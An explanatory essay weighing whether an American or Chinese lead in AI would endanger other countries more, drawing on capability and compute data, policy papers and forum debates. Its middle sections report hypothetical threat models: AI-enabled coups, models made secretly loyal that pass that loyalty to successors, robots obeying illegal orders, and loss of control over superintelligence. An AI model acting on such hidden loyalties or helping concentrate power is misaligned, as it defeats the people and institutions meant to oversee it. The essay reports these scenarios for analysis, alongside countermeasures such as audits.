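# Whether an American or a Chinese Lead in AI Would Be More Dangerous to Others

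## What the question asks and where the two countries stand

The United States and China have the two strongest artificial intelligence industries in the world, and no third country comes close. *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), a report from JPMorganChase's research centre, calls the contest "fundamentally a two-country race". Officials in each country warn about what the other would do with a lasting lead. Most people live in neither country, so they have reason to ask which of the two would do more harm to everyone else if it pulled ahead. Talk of winning and losing tends to skip this question. The question also covers harm at home, since a government with much better AI could use it against its own citizens.

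An AI lead here means that one country has a sustained advantage in the capability of its AI systems, the computing power behind them, or their use across its economy and armed forces. A country can lead in one of these without leading in the others. For example, it may build the best models but make little use of them in its factories, hospitals and army, while its rival gets more out of slightly worse ones.

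Leading in a technology does not by itself make a country a hegemon, a state strong enough to set the rules for other states whether or not they consent. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a blog essay that predates GPT-5, discusses electricity, the car and the computer. In each case a few inventors and companies got rich, every developed country ended up with the technology, and the balance of power stayed roughly the same.

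People who expect AI to be different usually have superintelligence in mind, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. A state that built it first might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the state could impose its will on all others and keep that position. Another possible outcome is loss of control, in which advanced AI acts against everyone's intentions, including those of the country that built it.

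### Harm to whom, and in which situation

Whether an American or a Chinese lead would be more dangerous depends on who is at risk. People in third countries, meaning all countries other than the United States and China, have no political standing in either one. Americans and Chinese citizens have to worry about their own government's AI as well as the rival's. Future generations matter too, because a strong enough lead might lock in political arrangements for a very long time. Evidence about one group is a poor guide to the danger for another, because a government can treat its own citizens well and foreigners brutally, or jail its critics at home and leave distant countries alone.

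The answer also depends on what kind of technology AI turns out to be. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert statements into three camps, each describing a different situation in which one country might lead.

According to the view called the replacement doctrine, AI will take over a large share of human work and speed up science and growth. It may concentrate wealth badly, but it will not produce a weapon that lets one country prevail over all others. The leading country would have a modest economic and military edge, and other countries would buy the technology, copy it or catch up.

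According to the dominance doctrine, once AI systems can do most of the work of designing their successors, the leading country improves its AI faster than its rivals do, so even a small lead grows. The leader then uses these systems to develop weapons: cyberattacks that disable a rival's ability to retaliate, missile defences good enough to undo nuclear deterrence, and coordinated drone swarms. With these, it can shut down every other country's AI programme, by threat or by force, with little harm to itself. All of this depends on the operators still being able to control the systems they have built.

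Proponents of the extinction doctrine agree about the speed but reject that assumption. They think nobody is on track to learn how to control superintelligence before somebody builds it, and that humanity will end up dead or permanently powerless whichever country does so.

Astral Codex Ten argues that there is very little room for a country to gain a decisive advantage with AI it can still control. If AI improves gradually, a country two years behind has somewhat worse AI, much as it might have somewhat less stealthy bombers. If AI jumps overnight from slightly above human level to godlike, nobody has time to correct it, so a takeoff sudden enough to produce a clear winner probably leaves the winner unable to control its AI. This objection to the dominance doctrine is stronger for an overnight jump than for a gap that widens over a year or two, and the doctrine may need only the slower version.

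If one country has a modest lead, a nurse in Nairobi might work at a clinic that runs a Chinese open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone can run and alter it) or pays for an American one. The risks to her are fairly mundane: a price rise, a supplier cut off by sanctions, cameras that the police buy from the cheapest seller. Kenya can play one supplier against the other, and she might reasonably call the country that charges less, or threatens less, the safer leader. If one country has a decisive advantage, Kenya has no second supplier or protector. Today's low prices are little evidence of how a government she cannot vote out would use power that nobody can check, so she may well change her answer. If nobody controls the AI, the leader's constitution and foreign policy matter to her only so far as they made that outcome more or less likely, and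 she would want to know which country would have taken more care or agreed to stop.

### The gap in late 2026

American companies have the best models that the public can use, and Chinese models are some months behind. Estimates of the gap vary depending on who measures it and how.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to find when a proprietary model first matched each open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 337, a score that an earlier Claude had reached 93 days before. Epoch AI, a research group, found a longer lag on its own index, with data that run to about the end of 2025. It found that every frontier model since 2023 had been American and that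 Chinese models had trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

The US government runs its own tests through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. CAISI (2026) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April. The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

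The gap is smaller in Chinese accounts. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in a state newspaper, reported in October that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at about 3 percent, down from about 9 percent in May. It also quoted Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who estimated that China has lagged by two to three months since DeepSeek's breakthrough. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which the same article cites, already had the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March, so the percentages depend on how performance is measured. They also do not convert into months, because on a test where every good model gets an almost perfect score, a model from last year may be only 2 percent behind.

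Part of the disagreement comes from the tests. Developers can tune a model to public questions, or train on them by accident. *How far behind are open models?*, a May 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show the same pattern. The model scored 75 percent on a well-known public set of software problems, against 81 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but only 42 against 78 on a private software test that CAISI wrote.

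On this evidence, three to eight months is a fair estimate of the gap, and the private tests are a reason to favour the longer end. This estimate covers only released models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, and a decisive advantage, if one ever came, would probably appear in those models first.

The United States has far more AI computing power than China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total, though the estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

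China's domestic chip production will not close the gap soon. Somala and Bye calculate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026) that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as its American competitor Nvidia. They blame much of the shortfall on US export controls, which limit the sale or supply abroad of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Cottier and Bye use satellite images in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (2026) to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American one. China does have electricity to spare. Yew and Wen's *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (2026) describes a vast expansion of its power supply that could help it narrow the gap if it can get the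 chips.

Anthropic and Zhang explain differently how Chinese companies stay within months of the frontier on so little hardware. Anthropic, which competes with these companies and lobbies for tighter controls, credits their talent but also blames loopholes in the controls and "distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Zhang points to efficient models, open development and industrial applications. The explanations are compatible, and they matter for how long Chinese companies can stay this close, because the US government could in principle close the loopholes but can do little about good engineering.

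China leads in open-weight models. The best American one in Raschka's comparison, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier in December, about three months further back than China's Kimi. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that closed models held the top four places on Artificial Analysis's main index on September 1 and open models held the next four. China's lead in open models is unusual for third countries because once a clinic or a ministry has downloaded a model, the developer cannot raise its price or switch it off.

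Adoption is harder to measure. China Daily reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models, with about 85 trillion tokens (fragments of text) in the 30 days to early October. Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash came third. But OpenRouter covers only part of the market, one where low prices matter a lot. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn only about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

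### How each government directs its companies

Private companies build America's leading models, and the federal government steers them mostly by deciding what they may sell and to whom. It has both tightened and loosened these controls. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China, and in January the Commerce Department began to review licences case by case. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Washington think tank IFP, estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. The administration's AI Action Plan promotes American AI abroad, on the theory that whoever supplies the world's AI systems gains global influence. The government also tests models, and for its July assessment CAISI ran versions of American models that had some safeguards switched off and are not available to ordinary customers. The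 federal government has mostly held back from regulating AI and has pressed allies to do the same.

China's developers are commercial companies too. Z.ai, which researchers from Tsinghua University founded in 2019, listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. But Chinese developers operate under the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), China's only ruling party, which has more ways to direct a company than an American president does. Rules in force since 2023 require providers of public chatbots to register with the internet regulator and to keep their output in line with "core socialist values". The state invests in chipmaking through a national fund, and its AI+ Initiative pushes AI into industry and government. According to Anthropic, the armed forces buy commercial models, including DeepSeek's. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who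 argues that Beijing used its crackdown on internet platforms to push large technology firms towards AI and driverless cars.

### Why the comparison matters in policy

Politicians and companies already act on the view that a Chinese lead would be worse than an American one, and the case for export controls rests on it. A report from the House Select Committee on the CCP argues for using American and allied control of chipmaking to keep the party from "durable leadership" in AI. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls for the United States and its allies to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

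Some people cite the same fear to argue for lighter regulation. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Supporters of the ban warned that America would otherwise lose to China, but it never became law. OpenAI, in a submission to the White House that spring, described "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and thinks it is self-defeating, partly because leads in AI disappear within months. He finds versions of it in China too.

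The question also comes up whenever someone proposes slowing AI development. The usual objection is that a pause would give the other country the lead, but that objection succeeds only if the other country's lead would be worse than whatever the pause was meant to prevent. People who raise it usually treat how much worse that lead would be, and for whom, as common knowledge.

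## Which political system would misuse an AI lead

The usual reason for preferring an American lead is that the United States is a democracy and China is a one-party state. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, an April 2025 post on the online forum LessWrong, Tomás B. (2025) asked whether anybody had ever spelled that reason out. (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party, USG is the US government, and AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most mental work.) Tomás B., a citizen of neither country, did not find the answer obvious. The post's 87 comments contain most of the arguments that people still use on both sides.

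No government has had superintelligence yet, so everyone in this debate is extrapolating from what governments have done with weaker tools. Most of the arguments are about how a government treats its own citizens, and people often don't explain why foreigners should care.

### Rulers who no longer need people

In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the best-known argument for fearing a Chinese lead. He argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be, while AI need not have any. A ruler with enough AI could use it to send an armed drone after every citizen, read everyone's messages, and list the people who disagree with the government, including those who have never said so. Anthropic repeated the point in May in *2028*, its paper on competition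 with China, and called the prospect of a CCP lead one of the greatest threats to a good outcome.

Step by step, the argument runs as follows:

1. Autocrats have depended on large numbers of people to watch, arrest and shoot, and some of those people refuse.
2. Powerful AI could do this work and would not refuse.
3. An autocracy with powerful AI could therefore repress its people more thoroughly, and for longer, than any autocracy has so far.
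4. The CCP is the autocracy most likely to have such AI.
5. So a Chinese lead would be more dangerous than an American one.

The comparison depends on an unstated premise, that an American government with the same AI would not use it in the same way. The argument about enforcers does not support this premise, because American presidents also depend on soldiers, police officers and civil servants. Without it, the conclusion does not follow, even if all the stated premises are true.

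Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies the same reasoning to every political system, including established democracies. In one of its scenarios, an army rushes to replace soldiers with robots because of tension with a rival power. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. Some of the robots then follow illegal orders, even though nobody who procured them was planning a coup.

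Amodei concedes much of this. He ranks the CCP as the first threat and democracies with advanced AI as the second, ahead of other autocracies and AI companies. He worries that because AI tools need so few operators, a democratic government could get around the safeguards that stop it from turning its army and spies on its own people. He also thinks it would probably be constitutional for the US government to record every conversation people hold in public. Until now nobody could have sorted through the recordings, but an AI could transcribe them all and work out who is loyal.

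The claim that AI would not refuse orders is doubtful, because refusal depends on training. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, quotes the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. In it the company compares Claude to a soldier who "might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters" and asks it to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. A developer can therefore at least try to train a model to refuse such orders. But Anthropic also notes that the constitution covers its general-access models and that some specialised models do not fully fit it, so an army that wants an obedient model can have one built.

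The claim about human limits is also easy to overstate. Human enforcers carried out the purges and mass killings of the twentieth century, so governments' need for people to carry out their orders was never a very strong limit. It has sometimes restrained them, however, and AI would remove that restraint.

The argument is still strong for Chinese citizens, who already live under an autocratic government with a high-tech surveillance system. Amodei says they are the people most likely to suffer from AI-enabled repression. For Americans, the argument is mainly a warning about their own government.

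The difference between the two systems shows less in how they treat foreigners. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a reply to Amodei posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that "authoritarian" describes what a country is like inside, while people outside need to know whether it is aggressive. This is a good objection to the usual argument, but it is weaker if the leading country ends up ruling everyone else, because the way it treats its own subjects then suggests how it would treat new ones. Amodei fears this case, in which a government that represses without limit at home has enough of a lead to conquer the world. Short of that, foreigners mostly encounter Chinese repression when their own governments buy Chinese surveillance cameras.

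Armies of occupation also need people. A government that fights abroad has to worry about casualties, mutiny and voters who want the troops home. Autonomous weapons would ease these worries for either country, but perhaps more for the United States, where politicians lose votes when soldiers die.

Anthropic's paper tries to connect repression at home with danger abroad by describing two versions of 2028. In the version Anthropic wants, America has a long lead, and Chinese companies have few customers outside a small group of autocracies. The lead attracts allies, who help extend it. In the version Anthropic fears, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China's military hackers have got further into critical infrastructure in most countries, and Huawei and Alibaba run data centres across much of the developing world, which gives Beijing influence there.

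The paper compares an American lead with a near tie. Anthropic's announcement of the paper mentions China overtaking America, but the scenario itself doesn't go that far. A tie may well be dangerous, since both sides would be tempted to cut corners on safety, but it would also leave other countries with a second supplier. The paper also includes no version of 2028 in which an American government misuses its lead. Anthropic writes of a lead for "democracies", yet every frontier laboratory in its preferred scenario is in the United States. Voters in other democracies, such as Germany and Ghana, would have no vote over any of those laboratories.

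Anthropic also stands to profit from its recommendations. Tighter chip controls and action against distillation would hold back its Chinese rivals, and government help in selling American AI abroad would enlarge its market. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, critics accuse the company of stoking fears to limit competition, and others point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. A commercial interest does not make the argument wrong, and Amodei also takes positions that could hurt his company. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, his later essay from 2026, calls for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and for a government power to block their release. Still, the commercial interest is a reason to look for what the paper leaves out, which is mostly the American half of the comparison.

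### Courts, reporters and voters

The missing premise, that an American government would not do the same, usually rests on checks and balances. Erich Grunewald argued in a comment on Tomás B.'s post that the world would be less likely to hear about reckless decisions and near-disasters if the AI project were Chinese, because the Chinese state controls the media, and gave the CCP's suppression of information about the origins of COVID as an example. The United States also has voters, a free press, judges and many non-profit groups. They might push a government project towards responsible decisions or stop someone who tried to grab power with an early AGI.

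Written out, the argument is this:

1. In the United States, courts, elections, journalists and employees who speak out can expose a government's abuse of AI and stop it.
2. In China the party controls the courts and the media, so abuses and accidents are more likely to stay hidden and go unpunished.
3. The American checks would go on working after somebody in the country had very powerful AI.
4. So an American lead would be harder to misuse.

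Few people dispute the description of China, though one commenter objected that top laboratories publish little wherever they are. The argument depends on the American checks surviving. Another commenter, sanyer, doubted that they would, because whichever group controlled a superintelligence would have as decisive an advantage over everyone else in its own country, including the other branches of government, as over a foreign army.

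When a judge rules that a surveillance programme is illegal, thousands of officials stop running it because they respect the court or fear prosecution. If AI systems loyal to the president run the programme, the judge has no officials to persuade. Strikes work because the government needs the strikers, and elections work because soldiers and officials will not follow a president who has lost one. A newspaper can still report on the programme, but somebody with power has to act on the report. Forethought expects all of these checks to weaken as AI takes over the work these people do.

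Someone outside government could also escape the checks. Forethought describes a chief executive who replaces staff with obedient AI and orders it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. Those models build the same loyalty into their successors, which the army eventually buys. Another commenter on LessWrong, mako yass, found such conspiracies implausible because they would need talented researchers who were all willing to do something plainly evil, trusted each other not to cheat, and could keep the secret from every government. Sanyer replied that the researchers could be AIs.

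That answer works only if AI can already do most of the research, so timing matters. With a modest lead, like the one China or America might hold today, the American checks are a real advantage. Officials still need people, people still leak, and judges still often get their way. If capabilities jump, the checks may fail before anybody has used them. Between those cases, a democracy has a period when it can still write rules that bind people. Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers, that auditors look for hidden loyalties, and that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Amodei wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons inside the country and a legal panel or court able to shut them off. He would also stop agencies from buying citizens' data in bulk from private companies, and would give anyone facing government action access to AI as good as the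 government's.

Americans can campaign for such laws, while Chinese citizens can do little to bind the party. This favors the United States, but Americans do not yet have most of the protections on Amodei's list. Competition among American companies also helps, since Forethought thinks a coup is significantly more likely when only one project is at the frontier. A government that merged the companies into a national project to beat China would remove that protection.

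An autocracy might be more careful than a democracy about building an AI that could overthrow it. MattJ, also on LessWrong, suggested that autocrats fear any kind of opposition and would therefore put tight restrictions on an AI that could become an opponent. The Chinese Communist Party censors chatbots for fear of what they might say about the 1989 Tiananmen protests, so it would be reluctant to build something that could remove it from power. GeneSmith replied that the Soviet Union took a lot of risks with its biological weapons programme when it was competing with the West. Fear of losing power also helps only if leaders hear about problems. A worried engineer in Beijing would have to report privately to officials and hope that they wanted to know, whereas one in San Francisco could also go to a newspaper.

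Most of the checks protect Americans, and American constitutional rights offer foreigners little protection abroad. The new limits that Amodei proposes would also mostly protect Americans. His ban on fully autonomous weapons applies to their use against Americans, and he accepts that democracies may need them against foreign adversaries, so the ban would not protect people in a country that becomes an adversary of the United States.

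The American system does give foreigners information. The world knows about the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance because Edward Snowden, an American contractor, gave the agency's documents to reporters, who published them. Foreigners could then encrypt their messages and complain to Washington. Snowden has lived in Russia ever since, so his case also shows how a government may treat the people who reveal such information. If an American laboratory came close to losing control of a model, the rest of the world would be more likely to find out than if the laboratory were Chinese. For people who fear loss of control, that may be the most valuable difference between the two systems.

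### A change of president

American presidents can be elected only twice, while China's legislature removed the limit on presidential terms in 2018 and Xi Jinping has led the country since 2012. A commenter called Afterimage, who is not American and expected little good from either government, thought this was the best argument for an American lead, because Donald Trump would be gone in less than four years and somebody more ethical might follow.

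This protects Americans a great deal, because they can remove a president who turns AI against them. It protects foreigners less, since American voters rarely choose a president for the sake of people in other countries. Many also argue that American foreign policy changes much less than the presidents do. Cuba has lived under an American embargo since the early 1960s, and both Joe Biden and Donald Trump backed Israel as criticism abroad grew louder. If that continuity holds, a foreigner with a grievance against one president will probably have the same grievance against the next.

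Thane Ruthenis had almost the opposite worry. Ruthenis argued that earlier administrations were slow bureaucracies that might have kept behaving more or less democratically out of habit, even with superintelligence, but that the present one is much more willing to push the limits of what it is allowed to do. This is a problem for the argument from replacement, because elections can remove restraint as well as restore it. JenniferRM thought Trump was an accident of America's voting system and that nobody like him would win with ranked ballots. Others answered that he had won nearly half of the popular vote, which makes his win hard to call an accident.

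Timing is a bigger problem, because Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028 and Trump's term runs until January 2029. If Anthropic is right, Trump would control the American lead when transformative AI arrives. A head of state with loyal AI could keep power after losing an election, and Forethought thinks that people who seized power this way might hold it indefinitely, with AI systems to carry on their goals. Anyone who prefers an American lead because a better president will come along is assuming that AI will arrive slowly, or that nobody will make their power permanent before the next inauguration.

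If a decisive advantage does arrive slowly, the two countries differ less, because Chinese leaders also get replaced, though less often and usually without the public having a say. After Mao Zedong died in 1976, Deng Xiaoping changed China more than most elections change a country. A lead that lasted thirty years without a decisive advantage would probably outlive Xi and several American presidents. Americans would still have the better method of replacement, since they can remove a leader by voting rather than waiting for the leader to die.

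In the fast case, much depends on who is in charge. Another commenter, robo, pointed out that people differ more within each country than the two countries differ from each other. This matters if one person or a small group ends up in control, because their character may then count for more than the constitution they ignored. Tomás B. thought that China's governing class was clearly more intelligent than America's. Perhaps it is, but promoting officials for competence and loyalty, as the Chinese Communist Party does, does not by itself select for restraint, and American primaries don't select for it either.

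### Whether a society can change its mind

Some people care more about what humanity eventually becomes than about who governs in 2030. In *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, OscarD (2025) asked what would happen if China gained lasting control of the future. The essay takes a fairly utilitarian view, in which the welfare of everyone who will ever live counts and rights matter mainly for their effect on that welfare.

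OscarD concedes more to the CCP than the party's critics usually do. With unlimited surveillance and no prospect of revolt, the party might fear dissidents less and let people speak more freely. Superintelligence might run a planned economy without blunders like the Great Leap Forward, the late-1950s campaign that ended in mass famine. In OscarD's view, the persecution of minorities would matter little overall because most of the trillions of future people would be culturally Han Chinese, though this might be partly because the state had brutally assimilated everyone else. OscarD tentatively expects life in such a future to be fairly good for the average person.

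The case against the CCP is that even a fairly good future might achieve only a tiny part of what was possible. In the last few centuries people have come to care more about the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals. OscarD's impression is that most of this moral change began in the West and reached authoritarian countries later, if at all. The best future probably depends on further changes that would look strange today, and people are more likely to find them in a society that allows argument. OscarD blames the mainland's government rather than Chinese culture, because Taiwan shares much of that culture and is far more pluralistic and liberal.

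In another discussion on the forum, *What are the arguments that support China building AGI*, a participant tested this openness by noting that people there can suggest China might look after global safety better than the United States does, and asking whether anybody on a Chinese forum could suggest the opposite without fear of the consequences. They fairly clearly could not. This supports OscarD's view of how moral change happens, because people need to be free to question a belief before they can revise it.

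The historical premise is weaker. OscarD offers it as an impression and notes some exceptions, such as the Soviet Union, which in some ways treated women more equally than the West did at the time. Western countries also ran the Atlantic slave trade for centuries before they abolished it, so part of their moral progress was ending their own large-scale wrongs. That progress also happened in a world of many states, where reformers could flee abroad and governments could see their neighbours doing better. An American monopoly on power would remove some of those conditions, just as a Chinese one would.

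OscarD concedes that authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control even when they were secure. The very large number of future people is also no comfort to a Uyghur or a Tibetan alive now, and OscarD accepts that a reader who values human rights for their own sake should judge a CCP-led future considerably more harshly.

Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, disagreed in the comments for different reasons. Dai wrote that the West has more utilitarians but also more people who believe that certain acts and even thoughts deserve eternal punishment. Dai added that Western government might not survive powerful AI, and that small groups could break away with enormous computing power and make their own rules. Dai was torn but thought a CCP-dominated future might be slightly preferable, despite a bad family history with the party, and considered both futures incredibly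 risky.

David Althaus then reported survey evidence on eternal punishment. Between 16 and 19 percent of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed unbearable, endless pain for people who deserve it, against 10 to 14 percent of Americans. This weighs against Dai's conclusion, but checks for careless or dishonest answers cut a sample of 2,980 people to 1,084, and Dai suspected that more careless answers remained among the Chinese respondents. Clare Harris, who analysed the data, replied that somebody clicking at random would be very unlikely to give the required combination of answers. Even so, a gap of a few percentage points between online respondents is very weak evidence of what either government would do with superintelligence.

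National values might not carry over to a superintelligence. Mitchell Porter argued on LessWrong that the differences between human political systems might hardly matter once a superintelligence exists, because neither the Communist Manifesto nor the Federalist Papers was written with godlike agents in mind. An AI's character might depend more on the culture and psychology of the people who trained it.

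OscarD's argument is strongest if the winner keeps an open society and nobody fixes the AI's values too early. In that case it favours the United States, mainly because future generations would benefit. Foreigners alive today would also gain something if American leaders take seriously the Western idea that all people have equal rights. But people who think their values are right for everyone may feel entitled to impose them, and several commenters feared an American lead for this reason.

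### Who would share the wealth

If AI does most of the work, the people who own it could take most of the income. Amodei himself warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* of an economy stuck on very fast growth and very high inequality. Several people in the forum debates thought this was the best reason to prefer China. Joseph Chu, commenting on OscarD's essay, described a future in which a few American AI companies own everything and the rest of the population survives on a basic income that lasts only as long as the owners wish. Chu contrasted this with a future in which a Chinese party that is still nominally communist finally gets the chance to share abundance widely, but admitted that the party might instead keep the benefits for itself, leaving people dependent on the state in much the same way.

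China's record gives this argument some support. Xi has promoted "common prosperity", a campaign to narrow inequality, and Chinese courts have started to protect people who lose their jobs to AI. *Китайский суд запретил увольнять сотрудника только потому, что его работу автоматизировал ИИ* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on a Russian technology site, describes a Hangzhou case in which the court ruled that a company could not lawfully dismiss a worker just because it had automated the job. *公司以“AI替岗”为由裁员 劳动者被判获双倍赔偿* (许, 2026), a report on a Chinese news portal, describes another worker who won double compensation after being dismissed on the grounds that AI had replaced them. These rulings make it more expensive to replace people, and American employers face no comparable rule.

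But these rulings are far from a plan for sharing AI's profits. They protect people who already have jobs, not graduates whom nobody hires. Pak (2026), in *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR, found that workers were still vulnerable because China's top leaders are pushing AI adoption and the economy is sluggish. And since the party controls the courts, it can change its mind about the rulings.

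China's welfare system is weak for a country that calls itself socialist. Household registration still ties many public services to where a family comes from, so migrant workers can miss out on them in the cities where they live. Pensions for farmers are tiny next to those of retired officials. In the 2021 speech that set out common prosperity, Xi warned against a welfare state that pays people to be idle. That attitude would be a serious problem in an economy where most people had no work.

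The American record is not encouraging either. A commenter called sammyboiz argued that for about fifty years the gains from productivity had gone to the very rich while working-class wages stagnated, and expected AI to continue the trend. Economists dispute how far wages stagnated, but inequality in the United States has clearly grown since the 1970s. The country has the means to reverse this. Amodei suggests wage insurance for people who have to take worse jobs and, if demand for labour falls permanently, a universal basic income funded by taxes on AI companies or capital gains. Voters could insist on such policies, but the companies that would pay the tax will have a great deal of money to spend on persuading voters to oppose them.

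Jackson Wagner, replying to sammyboiz, found the comparison mixed. Xi seems sincere about some socialist aims and can point to a large fall in extreme poverty, but the repression in Xinjiang, Tibet and Hong Kong makes it hard to trust him with everyone's future. The argument about enforcers is also relevant here. The CCP has a practical reason to keep its citizens reasonably well off, because it fears unrest. If AI makes unrest harmless, citizens can rely only on the party's beliefs. American workers would lose their bargaining power in the same way, but they would still have the vote. If elections still decided anything, that would be a slightly better guarantee than ideology.

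Foreigners can learn little from this about what they would receive. A basic income in Ohio goes to Americans, and common prosperity goes to Chinese citizens. The United States naturalises several hundred thousand people a year and China almost nobody, but this does not help the billions who stay where they were born. Amodei proposes that a coalition of democracies share chips among its members, spread AI's benefits to developing countries, and make it steadily less attractive to remain outside. Countries that are not democracies could join if they met its standards. A poor country's share of the American gains might therefore depend on its alliances and on whether Washington approved of its government.

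## How a dominant power treats weaker states

Since the 1970s, scholars of international relations have studied what makes a very strong state useful or dangerous to weaker ones. People in third countries can draw on this work to predict what an AI hegemon would do to them, but the scholars have few cases to go on. Only Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States since 1945 have led anything like a world economy, and both needed a great deal from other countries while doing so.

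### A leader that pays for order

The most flattering account of hegemony comes from Charles Kindleberger, an American economist who helped plan the Marshall Plan, the US aid programme for Europe after the Second World War. *A Really Big Question* (Cohen, 2008) traces the idea to Kindleberger's 1973 book on the Great Depression, where he argued that the slump went so deep because no country was stabilising the world economy. Britain had done so before the First World War but could no longer afford to, and the United States could afford to but was unwilling.

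Kindleberger treats stability as a public good. Every country benefits from a stable world economy whether or not it contributes, and one country's benefit leaves no less for the others. Each is therefore tempted to rely on others' contributions, and too little gets done. A hegemon is large enough to come out ahead even if it contributes the most. It keeps its market open to imports, lends abroad in downturns and supplies emergency money in a crisis, and weaker states benefit while contributing little.

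The political scientists Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner kept the idea of a hegemon but did not assume it would be generous. In their version, powerful states write rules that suit themselves. A hegemon may force markets open for the sake of its own security, or threaten to cut off trade unless others share its costs. Gilpin still thought that American dominance after 1945 had served the world well, because it held back protectionism and contained financial crises. In the 1980s he expected American decline to put these benefits at risk. But as Cohen points out, American power had declined much less than these scholars assumed, so the theory was never properly tested.

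Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, observed that both versions of the theory work only for public goods, which limits what they imply about AI. A published method for keeping AI under control and an early warning about an engineered virus are both close to public goods. Access to a model that runs on the leader's own computers is not, because the leader can cut off one customer and still serve the rest. An American or Chinese hegemon would therefore have a selfish reason to protect the whole world from AI accidents, but no such reason to share its best models.

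Kindleberger's reasoning does not depend on elections, so it implies that a Chinese hegemon would have the same motive as an American one. The United States has more experience as hegemon, but it is less clear whether it still wants the role. A recent model helps explain why a hegemon might give it up.

*Equilibrium Trade Regimes* (Carvalho, Monte and Ornelas, 2025) models a world in which the largest economy decides whether countries trade under rules or by bargaining power. Leadership passes between countries partly by chance. The leader can easily drop the rules, but creating them is hard. A country that is merely dominant prefers bargaining power, because it can use its size to demand better terms from the others. A hegemon is so much bigger that this approach hurts it. For example, a small country could build factories that serve only the hegemon's market, but once they exist, the hegemon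 can demand almost anything, so the small country never builds them. The hegemon does better by offering rules that it will keep.

In this model, only a hegemon creates rules. A dominant country may keep the rules it inherits, but only if it is patient, expects to lose its lead one day and knows that the rules would be fairly hard to rebuild. Rules are harder to keep when there are two leaders, because each gains by exploiting its own market power and would prefer that the other show restraint. The economists follow earlier work in assuming, rather than proving, that a hegemon prefers rules. They add that the United States no longer seems willing to underwrite a rules-based trading system, and that China has shown no desire to take over that role.

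These results don't depend on the leader's nationality. Small countries do worst under a leader that is strong enough to bully them but not enough to frighten them away, and a modest AI lead would put either country in roughly that position. A permanent AI lead might be no better, because the leader would no longer expect to lose its place, and small countries could not protect themselves by staying out if the leader could do without them or force them in.

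### Why a strong state might want consent

In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) studies what the winners of major wars do with the power they suddenly gain. A winner can dominate other states, abandon them, or build institutions that constrain every state, including itself.

A winner might choose institutions that limit its power because weaker states fear both domination and abandonment. If the limits are real, those states have less to fear and more reason to join. The winner gives up some gains now for a lasting order that others accept. Ikenberry writes that such an order "limit[s] the returns to power", much as a constitution limits what a party can do after it wins an election. His main example is 1944 to 1951, when the United States led the way in creating the United Nations, the Bretton Woods financial institutions, NATO and a security treaty with Japan.

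Ikenberry argues that democracies can bind themselves more firmly than other states, and that institutions hold best between democracies. An American AI hegemon would therefore be more likely than a Chinese one to offer a settlement that limits its own power, and weaker states would have more reason to believe the offer. A Chinese hegemon might make the same offer sincerely and still have trouble convincing them.

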